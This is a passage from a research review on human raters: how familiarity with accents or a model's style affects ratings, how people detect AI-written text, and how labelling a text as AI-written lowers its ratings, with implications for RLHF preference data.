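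The overall difference is 28 percentage points. The test for all three speakers together treats the 297 marks as independent, even though each examiner gave three. But the difference was also significant for each speaker alone, with only one mark per examiner.

Since everyone heard the same recordings, the speakers' ability can't explain the difference. But the examiners' exposure wasn't randomly assigned and was closely tied to where they lived. In Hong Kong, for example, all 20 examiners knew the Chinese accent. The examiners at each centre also listened to the recordings together, so local standards or room conditions could have affected a whole group.

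Carey, Mannell and Dunn (2011), in *Does a rater's familiarity with a candidate's pronunciation affect the rating*, report that the test centre also affected ratings, independently of familiarity. Examiners who were not native English speakers tended to give higher marks to candidates from their own country. They may have felt some loyalty to those candidates or been used to a different standard of pronunciation.

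#### Familiarity from studying a language

Another study looked at raters who had learned a speaker's native language, which is closer to a contractor learning a model's style on the job. *Raters' L2 background as a potential source of bias* (Winke, Gass and Myford, 2013) analysed the marks 107 raters gave to 432 TOEFL speaking test recordings by 72 native speakers of Spanish, Chinese or Korean. Most of the raters had studied at least one of these languages.

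The researchers used a statistical model that estimates how able each speaker is and how strict each rater is, to check whether raters gave a group of speakers higher marks than those estimates would predict. Raters who had learned Spanish were significantly more lenient towards Spanish speakers, and those who had learned Chinese were more lenient towards Chinese speakers. The researchers reported no such leniency among raters who had learned Korean.

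Winke, Gass and Myford (2011) had already described the same project in *The Relationship Between Raters' Prior Language Study and the Evaluation*. Only some of the raters who had studied the speaker's language gave significantly higher marks than expected. All the raters had received four hours of training, which did not remove the effect. However, the raters had presumably chosen which language to learn, and people who choose Spanish may already like Spanish speakers, so goodwill could look like an effect of familiarity.

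#### Easier to understand for whom?

An examiner who finds a familiar accent clearer may be marking correctly. *A neural and behavioural analysis of speaking test rater assessment* (2022) notes that marking guidelines often link pronunciation to how much effort the listener needs. Someone who knows the accent does need less effort. But the mark is misleading when it is meant to predict how well other listeners will understand the speaker.

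After months of working with one model, a contractor who rates clarity may honestly report that a dense answer is easy to follow, though a newcomer would struggle with it. Whether the rating is biased depends on whether the answer is meant for newcomers or for people used to the model.

The effect for text could be much smaller than 28 points. Accents can make speech hard to understand, so listeners can gain a lot from practice. Most chatbot answers are already readable, so raters have less to gain from getting used to them.

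How raters receive the material may matter more than familiarity. Carey and Szocs, in *Revisiting raters' accent familiarity in speaking tests*, tested 100 experienced raters who knew Brazilian-accented English but not the accent of Tok Pisin speakers from Papua New Guinea. Adding video to the sound raised the odds of a higher comprehensibility score by about 91% for the unfamiliar speakers and 92% for the familiar ones, a stronger effect than that of familiarity. But because all the raters knew the same accent, the study can't fully separate familiarity from other differences between the speakers.

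### Do markers change as they work?

Accent studies compare people who already differ in their past exposure to an accent. Studies of marking also follow the same people over time and mostly find small changes. In Davis (2014), 20 experienced English teachers scored recorded TOEFL answers before training and in three sessions afterwards, over about three weeks. Experience after the training had little effect on their scoring patterns.

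In England's national writing tests of 2008, markers had to mark a series of check scripts already marked by an expert panel. *Changes in the severity of marking* compared the two sets of marks. On the shorter writing task, experienced markers' marks started 0.4 below the experts' and new markers' marks started 0.9 below. By the fifth check, experienced markers' marks had risen by a quarter of a mark and new markers' by half a mark, bringing both groups closer to the experts. Changes on the longer task were not significant. The markers knew they could lose their jobs for doing poorly on these checks, so they may have taken more care than usual.

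Raters can also become more alike in severity. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, followed essay raters through five periods and found that unusually strict or lenient raters moved towards the average. Team leaders were receiving feedback on the raters' severity and passing it on, so the change may not have come from reading more essays.

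Over several years, raters can drift toward strictness or leniency. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes three annual rounds of a US school assessment. Raters became slightly stricter on short English answers. On essays, they became stricter on some qualities and more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on a student's result was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

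The severity of a whole group of raters can also change over time. *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time* (Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou, 2024) studied 104 raters who assessed 59,899 people in Finnish speaking tests between 2009 and 2019. The group became somewhat more lenient. Lead examiners and the switch between on-site and remote work also influenced the ratings, so experience was not the only possible cause.

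*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) found that the severity of individual essay raters changed unpredictably between 2002 and 2014. Groups of raters were more stable when the same people stayed than when many newcomers joined. A company that often replaces its raters might therefore see its labels change even if no individual rater's taste changes.

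Most of this drift would have no effect on preference labels. If a contractor starts scoring every answer half a point higher, both answers in a pair rise equally and the contractor's choice stays the same. Only a change that favours one style over another can alter the label. Marking studies usually measure overall severity, so their small effects neither establish nor rule out a growing preference for a familiar style.

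### Daily users and the GPT-4o protest

A possibly easier question is whether people who use AI heavily rate its work more highly. In Hymel and Johnson (2025), *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, 50 people described software they wanted built. For each idea, GPT-4 wrote one list of requirements and a freelance expert spent an hour writing another. The person with the idea then rated how well each list matched it, from 1 to 10.

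On average, the AI list scored 1.12 points higher. Hymel and Johnson report that people who used AI tools daily rated both lists higher and preferred the AI one, and they suggest that familiarity with AI output might be a reason. But 78% of participants were daily users, which leaves only about 11 people for comparison. The reported test has 37 degrees of freedom, which fits a comparison of the two lists among 38 daily users. If so, it shows that daily users preferred the AI list, but not that their preference was stronger than other people's. The researchers got no reliable results for people who used AI less often.

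The study could not have shown an effect of exposure even with more participants. People who like AI writing are more likely to use AI every day, so their taste may have caused their exposure. The AI list was also longer on average and was always labelled "Document 01", so its length or position could have helped it.

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that complaints filled a public question session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman said that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He also called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw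 models that people relied on for their work.

The protest shows that some users felt strongly about a model they knew, but it is weak evidence of how users in general felt. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reported that GPT-4o had been the default for most of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users. Even 70,000 complaints would have come from only one user in 10,000, and people who hadn't noticed the change or preferred GPT-5 had little reason to speak up.

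Their reasons were also mixed. Some had built working routines around GPT-4o, and some objected to losing the choice. Others may have preferred its warmth from the first day, in which case months of use would not have changed their taste. The protest was a reaction to losing access, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people could miss a model more even as they liked it less. We therefore can't tell from the protest whether long-term users would have picked GPT-4o's answers in a blind comparison.

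### When the preference depends on the rater's state

If exposure does change raters' preferences, would combining labels from many raters remove the change? Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) analyse a similar problem in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They hypothesise that stressful work, such as reading about abuse or self-harm, may lead raters to favour answers that offer immediate emotional support, but they have not tested this on raters. Their mathematics doesn't depend on the cause, so it can also describe raters whose preferences change with exposure to a style.

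The standard Bradley-Terry model gives each answer one score. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk let the score depend on the rater's state, s:

$$P_s(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A \mid s) - r(B \mid s)\big)$$

For exposure, the state could be the number of answers, n, that a rater has already read in a particular voice. One simple way to write the score is

$$r(y \mid n) = q(y) + h(n)\,v(y) + c(n)$$

Here q is the score a newcomer would give, v measures how strongly the answer has the voice, and h is how much the rater's liking for the voice has changed. The last term, c, is a general change in generosity. When the rater compares two answers, c cancels out, and the probability of choosing A becomes

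$$P_n(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(q(A) - q(B) + h(n)\,[v(A) - v(B)]\big)$$

h is positive if the rater comes to like the voice and negative if the rater tires of it. Suppose two answers are equally good to a newcomer, but only A has the familiar voice, so v is 1 for A and 0 for B. An h of 0.2 raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, and an h of −0.2 lowers it to 45%.

#### Why more labels may not help

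A reward model learns from a mixture of raters. Let f be the share of labels from raters whose preferences have shifted, δ the average change in their probability of choosing A, and p₀ the probability without any shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that the overall probability is then

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

In one invented example, 20% of labels come from raters whose preferences have shifted, making them 15 percentage points more likely to choose answer A. If the two answers are otherwise equal, A's overall win rate is 53%. Collecting more labels from the same mix of raters measures that 53% more precisely but doesn't move the expected result back to 50%. The margin of error is about 3 points with 1,000 independent labels and about 0.3 points with 100,000.

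The shifts would cancel out if, for example, half of the raters grew fonder of the model's style and the other half tired of it to the same degree. They don't cancel out if most raters shift in the same direction, even if each works alone. Such a shared shift could easily happen when a company has all its raters read output from the same model.

The shift also affects training. An increase from 50% to 53% in how often raters prefer A to B corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.12. With the training penalty β at 0.1, that difference could multiply the model's odds of producing A rather than B by about 3.3.

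A small workforce could make a large shift more likely. If the few people who produced most of Anthropic's early data gave most of their labels after getting used to the model's style, f could be well above the 20% in the example. But no one has measured δ for exposure, so the size and direction of the overall shift are unknown.

#### Why agreement is not reassuring

Companies often check raters by measuring how well they agree with one another. This can catch a rater who is careless or has unusual tastes, but not a change that all the raters share. If they all come to like a model's style, they may agree more than before.

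Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of similar answers may also make similar errors, so their judgments provide less information than their number suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent raters is

$$\frac{1000}{1 + (200 - 1) \times 0.1} \approx 48$$

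The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but doesn't change its expected size. The value of 0.1 is invented too, because no one has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

Existing preference data can rarely show how exposure changes ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that datasets often record when a rater made a choice, but usually not what the rater had read before or how long they had been working. Even a company with complete records would have to be careful about attributing a trend to exposure, because models improve, prompts change and managers revise the instructions during a project. Raters might therefore choose one style more often over time without any change in their taste.

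## Does knowing a model's style help people detect AI text?

Some people who often write or edit with chatbots recognise AI-written articles almost every time, but frequent use doesn't guarantee this skill. Six of ten frequent users failed to qualify as experts for the best-known study. In a larger experiment, how often people used AI did not predict how well they spotted its text, though practice with immediate feedback helped. Knowing a model's style can also mislead people when models change or when human writers use the same phrases.

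### Sensitivity and criterion

A reader who calls every text AI-written will catch all the AI text but also mislabel all the human text. A fair measure of detection therefore needs both the hit rate (H), which is the share of AI texts the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate (F), which is the share of human texts the reader wrongly flags. Psychologists use these rates to calculate sensitivity (d′), which is how well the reader separates AI text from human text, and the criterion (c), which is how readily the reader calls a text AI-written.

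$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who guesses has a sensitivity of 0. Readers with a negative criterion lean towards saying "AI", and those with a positive one lean towards "human".

Suppose an editor has a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 0, which means no bias toward either answer. The editor catches 69% of AI texts and wrongly flags 31% of human ones. After several news stories about cheating with AI, the editor becomes more suspicious, and the criterion falls to −0.5. The editor now catches 84% of AI texts but also flags half of the human ones. Anyone who counted only the AI texts caught would think the editor had improved, although sensitivity is still 1. Familiarity with a model's style could make people better at telling AI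 texts from human ones, or it could just make them more suspicious.

### What some frequent users can do

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. The human articles came from eight US publications. For each human article, a language model wrote a counterpart of similar length from the same title and subtitle. The first set had 30 human articles and 30 by GPT-4o. Four of the readers rarely or never used language models for writing, while the other five, mostly editors and writers, often did.

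| Readers | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four who rarely or never used AI for writing | 56.7% | 52.5% | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Five frequent users | 92.7% | 3.3% | 3.3 | 0.2 |

Both criteria are close to zero, so the groups were about equally suspicious. Only the frequent users could tell the articles apart.

The first set is biased in the frequent users' favour, because Russell and colleagues chose all five for scoring at least 90% on it. The same five then judged four new sets of 60 articles, which are a fairer test. In one set, GPT-4o had paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. For another, the researchers paid the five readers to list the cues they looked for, compiled these into a guide, and told OpenAI's o1-Pro to write articles that avoided them, which is called humanising.

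| Source of the AI articles | AI articles caught, average reader | Human articles wrongly flagged, average reader | AI articles caught, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 100% |
| o1-Pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| o1-Pro, humanised | 74.0% | 7.3% | 100% |

Paraphrasing made no difference. The lower averages for o1-Pro come from one reader, who caught 17% of its ordinary articles and none of the humanised ones. The other four readers caught 95% of the ordinary articles and 92.5% of the humanised ones. The majority vote of all five was wrong on only one of the 300 articles, which was written by o1-Pro.

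Individually, the five readers were right about 91% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong about twice in 300 articles, so good readers who make different mistakes are enough to explain the near-perfect result. They did look for different things. One noticed that the models often invented people named Emily or Sarah, who appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another focused on whether quotations sounded like real speech.

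The frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar and originality in about 24% each. They knew particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", and recognised models' neat, optimistic conclusions. The other four readers took any fancy word or a neutral tone as a sign of AI. They took correct grammar as a sign of a human author, although the models made fewer grammatical errors than people.

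### Why frequent use is not enough

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested 254 Czech speakers on 17 pairs of passages, each passage about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same text, one written by its human author and one by GPT-4o, and participants tried to pick the human one. A randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they were right.

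Participants who received feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. The feedback group's odds of being right rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not detectably improve. Because every pair contains one AI text, a general tendency to say "AI" can't affect the score. Sensitivity in such a test is √2 times the z-score of the proportion correct, or about 0.5 with feedback and 0.2 without. Both are far below the 3.3 for frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study.

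How often participants used language models did not predict their success in either group. But the margin of error is wide enough that the most and least frequent users, at opposite ends of an eight-point scale, could still differ more than twofold in their odds of being right. The result doesn't rule out a useful benefit from experience, but it makes it unlikely that AI use in general produces a difference as large as the one Russell and colleagues found.

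#### Kind of use

Milička and colleagues asked how often people used language models for any purpose. Someone who looks things up with a chatbot every day may pay little attention to its prose, while an editor who keeps removing the same phrases has reason to remember them. One of the four unsuccessful readers in Russell and colleagues' study used AI daily, but not for writing.

A contractor who compares answers for a living is somewhere between the two. The job requires close reading but gives no practice at telling AI text from human text, because the contractor knows AI wrote both answers. Neither study tested people who do this work.

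#### Length of the text

The GPT-4o articles and their human counterparts averaged about 640 words. If every sentence gave an equally useful, independent clue, sensitivity would grow with the square root of length. A reader's sensitivity would then fall from 3.3 at 640 words to about 1.3 at 100 words, which is enough to pick the human passage in 82% of pairs. This rough estimate suggests that length explains much, but not all, of the gap between the studies.

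Real clues are spread less evenly, and a 100-word passage may have no quotation or conclusion, which were among the frequent users' best clues. The Czech passages were probably also harder to tell apart because GPT-4o was given 500 words of the human author's text and told to continue in the same style.

#### Feedback

People who use a chatbot know which text came from it, but they seldom learn whether they guessed right about a stranger's essay. Milička and colleagues' participants were told after every guess. Shorter training may not be enough. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) gave half of 252 people three practice items with feedback and annotated examples before they judged three pieces of health advice. The training had no detectable effect.

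The topic mattered more than whether participants had lived with the condition. Across both groups, they got an average of 1.42 out of 3 right for advice on diabetes and 2.02 for advice on back pain. There were only three AI replies on each topic, so the difference could come from those particular replies. The replies also came from GPT-3.5, which is much older than current models.

Training can help people tell AI-generated content from real content without making them more suspicious, at least for images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), a 30-minute course raised analysts' overall accuracy from 72% to about 82%. Their accuracy on real images rose by 14 percentage points, so they did not improve simply by calling more images fake.

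#### Selection of the best readers

After one frequent user in their pilot study did very well, Russell and colleagues recruited ten more people with similar experience. They first tested the recruits on five articles that most pilot readers had got wrong. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those five went on to score at least 90% on the full set. Someone guessing would pass the five-article test about 19% of the time but would have practically no chance of also scoring 90% on the full set. The skill is therefore real, but the study doesn't show how well a typical frequent user would do, because it selected the best ones.

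Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also looked for an upper limit on human detection. Their 19 annotators, native speakers who studied or researched language technology, averaged 87.6% correct across about 8,800 examples in nine languages. They found human text more specific, more varied in length and structure, and richer in cultural detail than AI text.

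Most of these tasks used pairs of texts, which are easier to judge than single texts. A reader who gets 88% of pairs right would get about 79% of single texts right at the same sensitivity. Accuracy also ranged from 100% on several sets of news articles to about 50% on Arabic dialect tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia text. The study included no inexperienced readers, so it can't show how much of the annotators' success came from experience with AI.

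People can know a field well without knowing a model's style. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of experiments on detecting AI text, includes one in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.5, where 0 is chance, although they presumably read a great deal of student writing.

### How familiar cues mislead

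In an influential study, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) explained that people fail to detect AI text because they rely on intuitive cues that do not work. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants identified AI-written self-presentations, such as dating profiles, with only 50% to 52% accuracy, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). *LLM or Human?* (2026) notes that participants took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author, and Shulman and colleagues add that grammar and choice of topic misled them.

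Later studies found similar mistakes. Participants in Shulman and colleagues' study often thought AI advice on diabetes showed emotion, which they associated with people. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers recognised 58.6% of AI-written fake news as AI text, but only 44.6% of truthful AI text. They may have treated truthfulness as a sign of a human author.

Ease of reading can also mislead people. Milička and colleagues' participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs but tended to assume the easier passage was human. Without feedback, their odds of being right were 7.9 times as high when they found the human passage easier as when they found the AI passage easier. With feedback, the ratio fell to 3.4. Reading one model for months could make its prose even easier to read, so a contractor who shares this assumption might become more likely to mistake that model's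 text for human writing.

#### Accusing human writers

The phrases that models overuse came from human writing, and people still use them. When the frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study wrongly flagged a human-written article as AI-generated, they cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations, typically because the writer had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) cites research suggesting that human writing may be starting to resemble model output. If so, familiar phrases will become weaker evidence that a text is AI-written. Suppose a phrase appears in 40% of AI articles and 2% of human ones. Seeing it should multiply the odds that an article is AI-written by 20. If human writers start using it in 10% of their articles, it should multiply those odds by only 4. A reader who learned the cue earlier may still treat it as near-proof.

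The share of accusations that are false also depends on how many of the articles are AI-written. If 100 of 1,000 articles were AI-written, then at the rates in Russell and colleagues' first set, the inexperienced readers would flag 57 AI articles and about 470 human ones, so nearly nine in ten accusations would be false. Even a typical reader from the expert group would flag 93 AI articles and 30 human ones, so about a quarter would be false. The majority vote flagged none of 150 human articles, but with a sample that small, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%.

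Such accusations can be public. Desai and colleagues describe how a writer who went on to win the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced accusations of AI use in May 2026. Granta, the literary magazine that had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. The author was eventually cleared of misconduct. Readers also raise suspicions in Amazon book reviews. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* notes that these suspicions could come from people who can recognise AI text, people who can't, or both.

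Judging many texts in a row may make people more suspicious. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that 1,054 participants could not tell AI-written news from human-written news. After about 30 items, accuracy fell and people increasingly answered "fake". However, participants averaged only 2.2 judgments each, so few can have judged that many.

#### Confidence without accuracy

Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers were practically guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, close to the frequent users' 4.4. The mismatch was even worse in Milička and colleagues' study, where participants who got no feedback did worst when they were most confident, and were then right less than half of the time.

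Feedback made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. With feedback, their most confident answers were usually right. Average confidence hardly changed, at 4.2 on a seven-point scale with feedback and 4.3 without. People who read AI text every day but never check their guesses may become more confident but no more accurate.

#### Knowledge that goes out of date

The reader who failed on o1-Pro had caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles. They took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. Another reader, who relied heavily on words overused by ChatGPT, flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude set as AI-generated, after flagging none in the first set. Three others who had never used Claude caught at least 97% of its articles. Knowledge of one model can therefore carry over to another if it doesn't depend on a short list of words.

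Automated detectors have a similar problem. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models rewrite scientific abstracts and trained detectors on the results. They set each detector to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. For 18 of 20 new models, detectors trained on the same developer's earlier models caught at least 85% of rewrites. But they caught only 26.6% of rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their developers' earlier models.

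Keeping every old detector and adding a new one for each model solved that problem. Together, the 23 detectors caught nearly all the AI text, but they also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts because each wrongly flagged some that others didn't. A person who keeps adding new signs of AI without dropping old ones could also mistake more human writing for AI text. A single detector trained on all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

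### Public quizzes and AI-assisted writing

Public quizzes reach many more people than experiments do, but they seldom record how familiar those people are with AI. CJR, a magazine about journalism, asked readers to distinguish the opening paragraphs of five news stories from ChatGPT's versions. Nearly 1,500 responses averaged 59.9% correct. ChatGPT got four of the five right, but someone guessing would do at least that well about one time in five.

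A small majority chose the AI passages in the *New York Times* quiz, but readers were asked only which passages they preferred, so the quiz does not measure detection. FlowingData (2026) points out that human and AI writing are hard to tell apart in the quiz because its short, isolated passages don't need to hold together over a longer stretch. Preference and detection can still influence each other, because people may favour the passage they guess is human.

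In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read discusses an experiment in which people tried to tell AI poems from human ones and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Read argues that they could see a difference in style but misunderstood it, taking the simpler AI poems for human and the difficult human poems for AI. If that is right, they needed to learn which style belonged to which source rather than read more closely. Read also expects the cues to keep changing, as people online have already begun to suspect text with dashes and "not X but Y" sentences.

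Much current writing is part human and part AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that an AI detector would check their work. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one they thought a human had written. The judges didn't know that both writers had used the chatbot. They chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time.

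Tabach found no measurable difference in style between the two groups, and most writers had copied the chatbot's text almost word for word. The significance test treated all 1,999 choices as independent, but they involved only 41 pieces, each judged nearly 100 times on average. A few distinctive pieces could have produced the result. The study shows that "human or AI?" is an unclear question when people submit a chatbot's words as their own.

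People may detect AI text more easily when writers make little effort to hide their use of AI. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, two raters were fairly good at spotting AI-written survey answers, though they missed some and mistook some human answers for AI. The paper attributes much of their success to respondents not trying to avoid detection.

### People and machines

In Russell and colleagues' study, the commercial detector Pangram was the only program to match the five readers' majority vote. Its best version caught 99.3% of AI articles and wrongly flagged 2.7% of human ones. GPTZero, another commercial detector, caught 47% of humanised articles, and the open-source Binoculars caught 7%. The human readers could also explain their decisions, which matters when someone has to justify an accusation.

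General-purpose models have since caught up. Desai and colleagues gave the models one text at a time, with no web access or examples. On the same sample of documents, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, as many as Pangram 4.1, and flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. Its sensitivity (d′) was about 5.6, a rough estimate because it depends on a single false alarm. The models also give reasons for their answers, so people no longer have that advantage.

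They are also much cheaper. GPT-6.1 Sol cost 2.7 cents per document, while Russell and colleagues paid each person about $2.82 per article, or roughly $14 for five people to vote on one.

Language models can also identify individual writers. Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although the reviews had never been public. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it had rated as well known to it, but of less than 2% of texts by authors it had rated as completely unknown. It also named the exact model behind about half of the AI texts from three models released before mid-2025, but it never did this for models from 2026. These results are clearer evidence that familiarity helps than the studies of people are, though training on enormous amounts of text is very different from a person's experience.

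Language models can also rely on bad cues. Opus 5.5 sometimes reasoned that a text must be human because it contained a date from before chatbots were widespread. When it applied this reasoning to AI prose based on a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

A detector with a good overall score can also fail on particular kinds of text. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of mathematical passages by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI-written or mixed. The study's own text detector caught 27% of GPT-6 Astra's proofs. It caught 65% after retraining in which passages from the two models made up about 1.5% of the training data.

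## Does believing a text is AI-made change how good it seems?

People usually rate a text lower when they believe an AI wrote it, though the size of the drop varies widely between experiments. When people aren't told who made a work, they tend to think a person made it if they like it. Blind rating hides the models' names but not their styles, so a rater who recognises a style may still let beliefs about AI, or about that model, affect the score. There is very little direct evidence on how often this happens.

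### Changing only the label

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), paid online workers compared human texts with AI versions of similar length. Depending on the task, they chose the more readable introduction to a Wikipedia article, the better news summary or the more persuasive argument. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the human and AI labels swapped.

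In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin used the same three conditions to study literary style. The French writer Raymond Queneau retold a trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 different styles. Haverals and Martin took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched a named style, such as science fiction or Cockney.

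The table shows how often each group chose the AI text.

| Judges and task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus correct (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, rewording | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 |
| People, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 |
| People, arguments | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 |
| People, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| AI models, literary style | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |

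In Zhu and colleagues' study, the text labeled as human won about two thirds of comparisons on average, regardless of who wrote it. That corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.7, roughly twice what an answer gained from one standard deviation of typicality in HelpSteer. The texts were almost equally popular without labels, so the workers had little else to base their choices on. Seeing the labels side by side may also have suggested to them that the labels were supposed to matter.

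In Haverals and Martin's study, labels affected people less than they affected AI models, even though the human label credited the text to Queneau, whose reputation could have exaggerated the effect. When the researchers gave the models neutral labels, the effect was about as large as before, but they did not test neutral labels on people.

The task may explain part of the difference between the studies, since matching a style is a more definite standard than being readable. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke this rule nine times. People chose the faulty version 12 times out of 31 when it was correctly labelled as GPT-4's, and 6 times out of 33 when it was labelled as Queneau's. These numbers are too small to show that the human label made people less likely to choose the faulty version, but there is no sign that it made them overlook the errors. The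 AI models chose the faulty version 11 times out of 38 when it was correctly labelled, and 23 times out of 36 when it was labelled as Queneau's.

The AI models also changed their reasons to fit the labels. In a larger test, 14 models each judged the same pairs of passages with correct and swapped labels, and they switched to the other passage in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. When they argued in both conditions about whether a passage obeyed a formal rule, they reversed their argument 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. An explanation that mentions specific features of a text can therefore still depend on who the judge thinks wrote it.

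#### One text at a time

The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments by Raj, Berg and Seamans in which each person read one piece of creative writing. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written it and others that a person had. Across 27,491 people, the AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%. Individual experiments gave less consistent results. In one, the label reduced enjoyment but had no detectable effect on ratings of quality or creativity.

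Raj, Berg and Seamans tried many ways of changing the penalty, and none worked reliably. Asking people to judge a piece on its objective quality instead of its artistry made no significant difference. Giving the AI a name and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment, but this did not happen in two later experiments. The penalty also appeared when the texts were prize-winning stories by people, and it was about as large when stories were labeled as written by a person with an AI model.

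People who were more familiar with AI tools did not show a consistently larger or smaller penalty. Someone can use these tools without knowing a model's style, but the result gives no reason to expect that experience alone removes the bias. The experiments ended in June 2024, so they can't show whether attitudes have changed since.

### Do lower ratings change what people do?

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Everyone first read a short biography of Brown. Half then learned that ChatGPT had written the story, while the others could reasonably assume that Brown had. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations.

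The researchers interrupted the story before the end and asked people how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the rest. The two groups' average offers differed by 0.2 cents. The groups also differed very little in how many minutes of typing they would do to read the ending, and in how long they had spent on the story so far.

People may still have acted on their ratings. Across participants, a rating one standard deviation higher was associated with an offer about 4.8 cents higher. If the same relationship held for the label, the 0.28 standard deviation drop in ratings would lower the offer by only about 1.3 cents. The study's margin of error was roughly two cents, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

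About 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. In this group, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but they didn't offer to pay less. However, participants stated this preference after seeing the label, which may have influenced who expressed it. Developers use preference raters' ratings, so lower ratings for text labeled as AI-made could affect training even if they never affect spending.

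Evidence on trust is also mixed. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, cite an experiment by Li and Yang in which an AI label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found a text. They also describe a study of Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Participants who believed the set mixed human and AI profiles put less trust in the ones they suspected were AI-written. This drop in trust did not appear when participants believed AI had written every profile.

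That second result suggests a general dislike of AI text has little effect on preference raters, who usually know both answers come from AI. That dislike could still matter when a company includes some human answers, or when raters score single answers against what they would expect from a person.

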